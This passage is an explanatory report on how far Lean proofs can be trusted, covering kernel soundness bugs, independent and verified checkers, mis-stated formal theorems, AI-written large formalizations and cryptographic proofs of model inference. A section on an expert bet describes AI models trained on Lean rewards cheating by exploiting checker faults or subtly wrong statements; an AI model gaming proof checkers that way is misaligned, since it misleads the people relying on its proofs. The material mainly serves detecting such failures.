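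The mathematics behind Lean also suggests that developers can fix these bugs one at a time, which would not be enough if Lean's logic itself were inconsistent. Werner's translation and later work by Carneiro had already tied the consistency of that logic to that of an extended set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) goes further and shows that the two systems prove the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a valid disproof in Lean would imply one in this set theory. Kumar's disproof got through only because the program did not follow the logic.

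The two explanations are compatible. The kernel was weaker than its record suggested, because few people had attacked it seriously, and each fix has made it stronger. Someone who relies on Lean today needs to know how many bugs remain, and the number already fixed is a poor guide to that. Selsam's experience is a reason for caution, since the search in late July led to six changes and three more routes to False were still found within about three weeks.

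Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their method could help here. Suppose that two teams search the same version of a kernel independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ bugs, with m in common, a rough estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds six bugs, the other finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is ten. The teams have found eight different bugs between them, so about two remain. If they had only one bug in common, the estimated total would be 30, with 20 still to find. The method assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and that the teams search in different ways. If some bugs are hard for every AI model to find, the teams will keep finding the same easy ones, and the estimate will be too low.

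These numbers can't come from the bugs reported in 2026, because Lean's developers fixed each bug soon after they heard about it, so later searchers could not find it again. But researchers could run the experiment on an old version of the kernel, using different companies' models that have not been exposed to the bug reports.

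## Whether independent or verified checkers close the gap

A user who doubts Lean's official kernel can run the same proof through a kernel written by someone else, or one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. An independent kernel helps if it doesn't fail on the same proofs as the official one, and a verified kernel helps if its correctness proof covers the parts that would otherwise go wrong.

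### The case for several kernels

In March 2026 de Moura argued for checking Lean proofs with several independent kernels, because a false proof would then have to get past all of them. In slides from June, Lean's developers add that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Such disagreement can arise on an ordinary proof, without an attacker, so developers can work out which kernel is wrong before anyone misuses the bug.

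The bugs of 2026 test the argument. The table compares the official kernel with Carneiro's lean4lean and with nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It draws on the release notes in the Lean Language Reference and on Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, which describes a bug in nanoda.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursor rules compared with themselves | Rejects the test proof | Accepted a proof of False until Bailey fixed it | Rejects the test proof |
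| Free variables in opaque declarations (14484) | Accepted a proof of False | Not reported | Not reported |
| Phantom parameters (14576), used in the Collatz proof | Accepted the proof | Did not have this bug, but a week-old version accepted the proof through another one | Had the same bug |
| Types at the bottom universe level (14613) | Had the bug | Would have protected users, according to the release notes | Not reported |
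| Grouped equality results (14806) | Accepted a proof of False | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Statements mistaken for data (14807) | Accepted a proof of False | Accepted it too | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing reference count (14838) | Accepted a proof of False | Unaffected | Not reported, but it runs on the same runtime |

The opaque-declaration bug could not get past Comparator. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped four of the other five bugs in the official kernel. A second checker is therefore well worth running, but it is far from a guarantee. Five bugs are a very small sample, and most of the people who found them were attacking the official kernel. Someone trying to fool both checkers would presumably succeed more often.

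Lean4lean adds less protection than a third kernel should. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it directly from the official C++ code. As a result, it shared the Collatz bug. But a port can also differ from the original in useful ways. For example, lean4lean seems not to have been affected by issue 14807, although nanoda was.

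Running the official kernel twice would not have caught issue 14806. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the affected versions rebuilt the same faulty recursor when they rechecked the exported proof, while kernels that built the recursor in their own way rejected the proof.

### One proof, two unrelated bugs

The Collatz proof is the most awkward case for de Moura's argument, because the official kernel and nanoda had different bugs. Nanoda checked the phantom parameters that the official kernel skipped, but it failed to check a type's name in one kind of expression. The proof therefore put an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted where the official kernel never checked.

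Two unrelated bugs would rarely affect the same ordinary proof, but an attacker can deliberately write a proof that exploits both. This won't work for every pair of bugs, though the Lean Language Reference acknowledges that the phantom-parameter bug was suited to such combinations.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's conclusion that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the trick needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. This advice is sensible, but it would not have been enough a little earlier, because until Bailey fixed nanoda, even the latest versions of both kernels were open to the attack. In another comment, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, de Moura predicted: "This is going to keep happening."

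### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

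Six of the students' versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But on 1,255 inputs two or more versions failed together, which is about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed. Sometimes several students had made the same mistake, and sometimes they had made different mistakes in handling the same awkward situation, such as points that lie on a straight line.

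Knight and Leveson's counts also show that a second program helps a lot. Two versions picked at random failed together on an average of about 13 inputs, compared with about 700 for one version alone. But multiplying the two failure rates would have predicted a joint failure only about once in three million inputs, which is too low by a factor of more than 30.

Kernels might do better, because their authors are specialists and can learn from each other's bug reports. However, the million inputs were random, and nobody was searching for ones that would make two programs fail together. The students also had a written specification, while Lean kernel developers have had to rely partly on the official kernel's behavior.

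### What the Lean Kernel Arena measures

Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to compare Lean checkers on the same exported proofs. In late November it had 277 tests, made up of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs, and 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject. A checker may also decline a test, and a crash or timeout counts as declining.

The arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. Ties go to the checker that gets through Mathlib fastest, and checkers that can't handle Mathlib rank below those that can. Putting soundness first makes sense, but it means a checker loses little by declining tests. Breitner's deliberately simple checker, mini, declined 66 of the 247 tests that have a right answer. It still ranks above lean4lean, which declined none and rejected every invalid proof, but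 also rejected seven valid ones.

The arena had five checkers in February and 36 entries by late November. They cover 14 programming languages, including COBOL and the typesetting language TeX, and one, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes, runs on the virtual machine of the Ethereum blockchain. The results for the 97 invalid proofs were:

| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rejected all 97 | 15 |
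| Accepted none, but declined some | 12 |
| Accepted at least one | 9 |

One of the nine, vow-lean-kernel, accepts two of the invalid proofs, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

A perfect score mostly shows that a checker avoids known faults, because its developers can download all 97 invalid proofs and revise the checker until it rejects them. In February, the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) reported that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean could each pass every test, though not all at the same time. Five months later, people began finding new ways to get the official kernel to accept invalid proofs.

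### How many designs there really are

Many of the 36 entries are variants. Kefir and kefir-wasm come from the same version of the source code, as do metalean-slow and metalean-fast. Three entries called tenet, written in C#, Haskell and Java, look like versions of one design. Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua, written in Lean, Rust and assembly language, decline the same nine tests, which suggests they also share a design.

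Grouping the entries with related names leaves 26 families, or 25 if lean4lean is counted with the official kernel. The number of separate designs is probably lower, because anyone who writes a new kernel can read the published code of the old ones. The developer of kiota evidently saw a need to rule this out, since Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes it as "Not a nanoda fork."

The results don't show which entries AI systems wrote. But many kernels appeared within ten months, some in languages few people would choose for the job, so AI systems very likely wrote a good share of them. If the same model wrote several, they might contain the same mistakes even without copied code.

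The errors in the arena do overlap. The nine faulty entries accepted invalid proofs 29 times, but these errors involve only 14 of the 97 proofs. Six entries from four families accepted the same invalid proof, which tests the recursor rules for nested types. That would be extremely unlikely if the errors were spread at random. As with the students' programs, some cases are evidently harder than others.

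An unclear specification makes this worse. Breitner wrote in the February discussion that the specification for external checkers was not clear, and asked whether it was the official kernel, including its odd behavior in corner cases. If so, a developer who matches that behavior exactly will also reproduce the kernel's bugs.

Disagreements between checkers are also hard to interpret when nobody has written down what a checker should accept. In January, nanoda accepted "theorems" whose types were not statements, which the official kernel rejected. Nobody could use this to prove False, so it was arguably harmless, but Bailey changed nanoda to match the kernel. A written specification would give developers another way to settle such cases, and they need one to prove a checker correct.

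### Checkers that come with a proof

Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, in 2022. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proven to produce machine code that behaves as the source code specifies. They proved that every theorem the running system produces is true under the standard meaning of higher-order logic, whatever program the user runs inside it.

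Because the proof extends to machine code, it covers much more than the kernel's rules. CakeML's developers verified its memory management and large-number arithmetic, the same areas in which Lean's reference count overflowed and GMP had errors.

CakeML also has a good defense against Thompson's attack. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant HOL4, which produced the machine code along with a proof that it was correct. No ordinary compiler translated the source, so none had the usual chance to insert hidden code, although an ordinary compiler did build HOL4.

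Candle's correctness proof still depends on an assumption about set theory, and it assumes that HOL4 checked it correctly, that the real processor behaves like its mathematical model, and that the operating system loads the program and displays its output faithfully. Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, so it can't directly check a Lean proof.

The company of Kumar, who published the Collatz "disproof", benefits from doubts about Lean's kernel because it uses Candle. But the bug was real, and anyone could reproduce it.

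MetaRocq is a description of Rocq's logic, written in Rocq, together with a type checker. Its developers proved that the checker accepts exactly what the described rules allow. They assume that calculations in the logic always end, which they can't prove within Rocq. They also assume that the test for acceptable recursive functions has certain properties, though Rocq has a history of bugs in this area. The proof covers only MetaRocq's checker. Rocq's everyday kernel is written in another language and could still have bugs that MetaRocq's checker lacks.

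Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly so that people could prove things about its code. *Lean4Lean* reports progress on formalizing Lean's type theory, but not a finished correctness proof. As of September 2026, one of the main gaps was inductive types, especially nested ones. Lean4lean's Collatz bug was in the code for these types, where a correctness proof should have exposed the missing check.

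Con-leche's consistency proof is finished, but con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so a proof about its source code could not have ruled out the reference-count bug. A version in Rust or assembly language avoids that dependence, but its users need a reason to believe that the translation is faithful. Con-ron and con-agua seem to be such versions.

Independent kernels can help check a verified one. The arena's valid tests include a large file called con-leche, which appears to come from the con-leche project. The official kernel, nanoda and 25 other entries, including con-leche itself, accept the file. If it contains the consistency proof, a bug in any one of those kernels is unlikely to be why people believe the proof. Con-leche's own acceptance adds little, since con-leche is checking itself.

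### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what any of these proofs can achieve without further assumptions. Under the theorem, a consistent system with explicit rules cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic.

Suppose a checker accepts every proof that Lean's rules allow, and someone proves in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that the checker never accepts a proof of False. This would also be a proof, within Lean, that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof can exist only if Lean is inconsistent.

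Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent developers from proving that a checker follows its stated rules. To prove that the rules are also consistent, they can add assumptions. Candle's proof assumes that a large enough mathematical universe exists, which HOL4 can't prove, and MetaRocq's proof assumes that calculations end, which implies that the logic is consistent.

Lean offers another option, because a single proof uses only a limited number of its universes. In principle, Lean can use higher universes to prove that its logic is consistent when restricted to, say, the first five. But anyone who doubts the higher universes has no reason to accept that proof.

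This limit matters less than it may seem, because every fault in the table of Lean bugs was in a program, and Werner's and Carneiro's results already give good reason to trust the logic. A proof that a kernel follows its rules would address the problems people had in 2026, even if it didn't show that the rules are consistent. It would not address a theorem whose formal statement differs from what its author meant.

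### A bet on the experts

If a false proof does get past the checkers, people may still notice that something is wrong. In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on how quickly they would, with the loser paying a charity of the winner's choice. The first, who works on formal methods and cybersecurity, wins if all of the following happens within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
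- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a fault in Lean or because its formal statement is subtly wrong.

The first bettor argues mainly that AI companies have a strong incentive to train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training repeatedly produces models that cheat. The second bettor, who writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects models to cheat, but thinks that exploits are brittle and that experts will spot them quickly because Lean gives them so many ways to inspect a proof. If a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year, the second bettor would win.

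## Correct proofs of the wrong statement, and software around the proof

Even a bug-free proof checker works only on the formal text it receives, so somebody has to read that text and decide whether it matches what people want. A similar problem arises when a verified program runs with software that the proof doesn't cover, such as the code that opens a file before the verified part starts.

### How a proved statement can be nearly empty

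If a sorting specification requires only that the output be ordered, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A careful reader will probably notice this mistake, but mistakes inside a definition are harder to see.

Suppose an engineer wants a routine that finds a number in a sorted list of whole numbers, none of them negative. The specification is that if a list a is sorted and contains x, then search(a, x) is a position where a holds x. The engineer defines "sorted" as

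$$a_i \le a_{i+1} \quad \text{for every position } i.$$

This has an easily missed error at the last element, which has nothing after it. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so the engineer uses a lookup that returns 0 beyond the end of the list. The list 1, 2, 3 then doesn't count as sorted, because 3 is greater than 0. The only nonempty lists that count as sorted are those made up entirely of zeros. A routine that always returns the first position meets this specification, and a sound checker will accept the proof.

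If the engineer used the same definition to specify a sorting routine, someone would soon notice the mistake, because no routine can rearrange 1, 2, 3 into a list of zeros and every attempt at a proof would fail. In general, a mistake that makes a statement too strong also makes it harder to prove, while one that makes it too weak makes it easier.

This matters more when AI systems try to prove many statements at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection has formal versions of 1,000 open problems, and mistakes in formalization make 20 of them easy. An AI system proves all 20 and 1% of the other 980. About two-thirds of its roughly 30 proofs are then of the wrong statement, even though only 2% of the collection was faulty.

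A website that tracks the problems posed by Paul Erdős published guidance on AI-generated proofs after receiving them for several months. The mathematician Terence Tao recommended the guidance and warned that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence, but may be worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may use extra axioms or malicious metaprograms, or a subtle error in the formal statement may allow a proof "on a technicality". For example, a problem might ask for a set of numbers with some property, and the formal version might not exclude the empty set.

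Even when the statement is correct, the software around the kernel can report an invalid proof as valid. In 2025 a reader noticed that some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. In an old version of Lean, a search command that failed could fill the gap with the placeholder "sorry" and give no warning. Listing the axioms these proofs relied on would have exposed the problem.

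### Keeping the statement short enough to read

In September 2025 an AI system called Gauss produced a large Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how often prime numbers occur. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, asked how anyone should check such a project, and proposed the following routine:

1. Trace the main theorem and every definition it depends on.
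2. Copy only these into a separate project, with "sorry" in place of the proofs.
3. Read that project by hand.
4. Run lean4checker on the full project.
5. Use a tool to confirm that the statements in the full project match the ones people read.

Comparator now does the last step. The routine can save a great deal of reading, since the prime number statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. But Mathlib's definitions rest on other definitions, and a reader has to stop somewhere. Rute suggests tracing these back to common definitions with many theorems about them. This is reasonable because a wrong definition of a prime number, for example, would have made many familiar theorems impossible to prove.

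For newer definitions, Rute recommends short test theorems like those used in an earlier project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Ideally, only one definition passes all the tests. Even two simple tests, that [1, 2, 3] is sorted and that [2, 1] is not, would have exposed the engineer's mistake, because nobody could have proved the first. An AI system can safely write the proofs, because the kernel checks them. People still have to read the test statements, but that is usually easier than understanding the definition.

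People can also agree on the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) calls for files of such statements for many open problems. These files make it harder to adjust a statement to suit a proof, although Rute notes that the agreed statement could itself be wrong. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, needed over 4,000 lines of supporting material that Mathlib lacked. Fewer people have used the definitions in that material than Mathlib's, so they need more checking.

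This approach suits famous problems best. Timothy Chow observed that it is much harder to help an ordinary referee confirm that a Lean theorem matches a little-known lemma in a new paper. Many people have examined the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, but perhaps only the author has examined the formal version of the lemma.

### When an AI system also writes and explains the statement

Tao considers subtly wrong statements a particular risk when an AI system writes them. If the same system then writes the proof, no second party has to work out what the statement means. Suppose the system also summarizes the search specification as "the routine finds x in any sorted list", which is what the engineer wanted but not what the formal text requires. A reader who compares the summary with the original request will not discover the error, because the two agree.

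Extracting a short file from the AI system's project doesn't solve this, because the AI system wrote that file too. People have less to read, but they still can't trust the file until they have read it. A second model could describe the formal statement without seeing the request, though it might make the same mistake as the first. In Hickey's method, the kernel checks that a simpler restatement follows from the original. This prevents the restatement from claiming more than the original, but people must still judge the restatement. Test theorems have the advantage that a person can know the right answer in advance.

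In Anthropic's run on Fermat's Last Theorem, AI agents wrote all the intermediate statements and usually had other agents check that each was true before work on it began. According to Anthropic, this caught several false statements early. But on the last day, an agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

Later that day, an agent approved a second false lemma because it canceled a multiplication that cannot be canceled. (Similarly, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2 on a 12-hour clock.) The agent found its mistake after another agent objected.

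False lemmas like these waste time, but they can't make the final theorem false, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false lemma. A final statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because no later step depends on it, so no failure reveals the weakness.

### How much people had to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually good case for a short trusted statement. For all whole numbers n ≥ 3 and all positive whole numbers a, b and c,

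$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

The final statement is one line long and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic reports that its proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Comparator matched the statement to a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and the project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem. Even a one-line statement may need explanation, though. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, an entry in a list of problems, gives the formal statement only as "FermatLastTheorem", so a reader has to look up the definition.

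Someone who cares only about the final theorem can ignore the definitions that the agents wrote for its proof. Even if the agents had defined "modular" incorrectly, every step in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would still have to be valid. Using the intermediate results requires checking both the definitions and what each result states. The project's versions of theorems by Ribet, Mazur and Wiles cover only the cases that this proof needs, and its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

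Prove2Me, the platform that coordinated the agents, also needed checking. It marked a theorem "Proved" after compiling its proof against the statements the proof relied on, one theorem at a time. Without another check, two false statements could each appear proved because each relied on the other. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as one Lean project, which rules out such circular proofs. Before this, one agent insisted on the wording "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

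Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with the five-year grant to formalize the theorem, also checked the proof. The Next Web reports that he compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool and asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He then read the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a convenience tactic. This was a sensible way to look for tricks, but he had to trust the agent not to miss any lines.

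In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. It took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas proved in the first run. A mistake in a milestone could have misdirected the agents, but a reader still needs to check only the final statement.

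The classification of finite simple groups requires more reading. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to write a 43.1-million-line Lean proof that the known list of these groups is complete. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations and 715 source papers and books in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, and the team had to find a different route for one of them.

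The theorem itself is short, but each of its terms needs a definition. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) had already stated it in an earlier version of Lean, without a proof. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Two of the families are the cyclic groups of prime order and the alternating groups, and the other 16 consist of groups of Lie type.

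The most serious mistake in these definitions would be to include too much. If "sporadic" meant any finite simple group outside the other families, for instance, the theorem would be trivial. Leaving out a real finite simple group would be less serious, because the theorem would then be false and nobody could prove it. Van Doorn defined most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy. Each presentation describes a single group, so even a mistaken one can let in only one group. The infinite families therefore need the most careful checking.

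Test theorems can help here too. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Size alone is not always a sufficient test, because two of the families contain different groups of equal size, which Höhn tells apart by counting types of elements that are their own inverses. Before using these results to test Axiom's definitions, someone would have to prove that both projects' definitions describe the same groups.

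A library of formal proofs has many statements to check instead of a single final one. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry for people and AI agents to reuse. Permanent tags link the Lean declarations to the original text, so readers can compare the two versions of any part they want to use.

| Formalization | Lines of Lean | What a reader has to check |
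|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | 13 million | One line, and the Mathlib definitions behind it |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | About 1.9 million | The same theorem |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | A short theorem, and the definitions of 18 infinite families and 26 single groups |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | Every definition and theorem that the reader wants to use |

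### Faults just outside the proof

Verified software needs a specification too, but it also has to work with files, networks and other programs. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data under a gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(data)) = data.$$

The theorem that decompressing lean-zip's output returns the original data would also hold for two programs that just copied their input, so lean-zip needs its other proofs, which cover parts of the compression format. The theorem applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker can send a file made another way.

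kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it fails. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, the agent found two faults.

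One bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, and it calculated that total as a 64-bit number, which can't exceed 2^64 − 1. If the size stated in a malicious file was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the total wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them, which could overwrite other memory. The bug affected every Lean 4 program that read files in this way, and a 156-byte file was enough to trigger it.

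The other fault was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which no theorems covered. The code used the size given in the file without checking it, tried to reserve several exabytes of memory, and crashed. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code.

Earlier tests had shown the same pattern. A 2011 study tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. According to kirancodes.me, the study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, but none in the protocols the proofs covered.

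The compiled program may also differ from the definition in the proof. Ilunga used such a difference to get Lean to accept a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's definition gave an empty string when extracting text from an extremely distant position, but Ilunga found that the compiled function returned the whole original string.

### Verified code with unchecked proofs

Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptography library that includes ML-KEM, a standard method, designed to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on secret keys. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and a false lemma in one of the proofs. Symbolic Software sells security services and was already in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, but it published the relevant lines of code, so others can check its findings.

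One error was in a rounding rule. A program can round a division by N to the nearest whole number by adding N/2 before dividing and then dropping the remainder. ML-KEM's compression step divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Its decompression step divides by 2^d and should add half of 2^d, but the specification added 1,664 there as well. With d = 1, decompressing 0 should give 0, but the specification gave 1,664 / 2 = 832.

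The other specification error was a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. The false lemma implied that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, were all 0 or 1. Someone had apparently copied the bound from a similar lemma and forgotten to change it.

The program was correct in all three places. If anyone had run the complete proofs, the checker should have reported that the program and the specification disagreed. But by default, the checker accepted some modules without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated job that turned full checking on, although Cryspen's status page listed one of the unchecked modules as fully verified. The specification errors had been there for 18 months.

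Symbolic Software argues that complete proofs would only have shown that the program met the wrong specification. This seems mistaken, since a correct program can't meet a specification that requires different results. Trying to complete the proofs would therefore probably have led the developers to the errors.

Before these three findings, Cryspen had replied to an earlier set of reports that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". As its critics quote the reply, Cryspen blamed one earlier fault on fallback code for a particular platform and another on an unverified wrapper around verified code, and said it would be very interested in any bug that verification should have caught. The critics complain that the reply ignored four of the six known vulnerabilities, five of which they had reported. One of the four was a counter that could wrap around to zero and let attackers forge encrypted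 messages.

Cryspen's defense is narrowly true, because the three later findings were errors in the specification and proofs, not in the running program. But users who read "verified" will assume that a checker has accepted the proofs, and the default build had skipped that step for these modules.

### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

Most proofs about software concern source code, so users must also trust the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, avoided this for xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. They compiled it in the ordinary way, then proved a theorem about the resulting bytes and those of the initial disk. Their proof covers how a formal model of a RISC-V processor executes those bytes, including interrupts, memory access by devices and sudden power failures.

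If a compiler bug or a hidden attack like Thompson's made xv6 violate its specification, the proof could not be completed. Nobody needs to trust the compiler, the linker or the tool that built the disk, because the proof covers their output.

The researchers still trust the Rocq proof checker and their model of the hardware, and somebody has to understand the theorem. Rocq is a compiled program too, so a corrupted compiler could in principle affect the check. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the whole proof to Lean, so an attacker would now have to corrupt two proof assistants. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, as well as one in the official RISC-V hardware model and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean.

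Their main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This guarantee is easy to understand and depends on nearly everything in the operating system working properly. But a machine that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. The theorem does not guarantee that programs keep making progress or that one program's data stays secret from another.

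The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of source code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. For seL4, the earlier verified system that took 20 person-years, the ratio was about 23. Even so, the xv6 project took only 102 days, because AI agents wrote most of the proofs and nobody had to read them. The researchers still had to plan the work closely, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

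Other projects are applying this approach to software in wider use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Users of these libraries don't have to trust the compiler for the properties Claude proved, but they need to know which properties those are.

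## Proofs of computation in use: costs, failures and cryptographic assumptions

A proof about compiled code doesn't show that a company's servers ran that code. People who use AI models over the internet face this problem with every prompt, because they see only the reply. The provider could quietly switch to a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text in transit. A succinct proof can expose both, and by November 2026 researchers could produce one for a model with 400 billion parameters.

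### What it costs to prove a reply

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply this way would take about 18 days, but this estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. The prover can instead wait until the reply is complete and prove a single pass of the whole text through the model, which gives the model's prediction at every position. At zkLLM's speed this would take about 13 minutes.

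Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a much faster system. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and each reply can then come with a proof that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number.

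The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM and two other recent systems. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one of them. The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Attestable, a startup, calls its own figures alpha results, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
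|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion per token) | One H100 | 110 | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, but this doesn't show that it is more efficient, because Solberg's baseline is Sable's own software for running the model, while Anthropic's is vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

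Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds with FlashProve, using 24 processor threads, and 19 seconds with Sable on one core. This is much slower than running the model, which FlashProve's overhead implies takes only about 0.13 seconds of GPU time for 1,024 tokens. But the verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights, which an outsider couldn't get for a private model anyway.

Proving takes a lot of computation because the prover must account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. Proofs also need exact arithmetic on larger whole numbers, whereas AI chips work fastest with low-precision numbers.

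The need for exactness changes the model slightly. Language models normally use rounded arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU may add in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and a single changed token can change everything after it. Sable therefore proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. On a standard collection of text, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's whole-number version differed from its original at 7% to 9% of positions on two sets of text. Test scores for the original model may therefore not apply exactly to the version the proof covers.

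Solberg also points out gaps in what FlashProve checks. By default, a proof covers one token, the most likely continuation of the text. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that chatbots often make between likely tokens, and it doesn't detect when someone has cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a private model completely.

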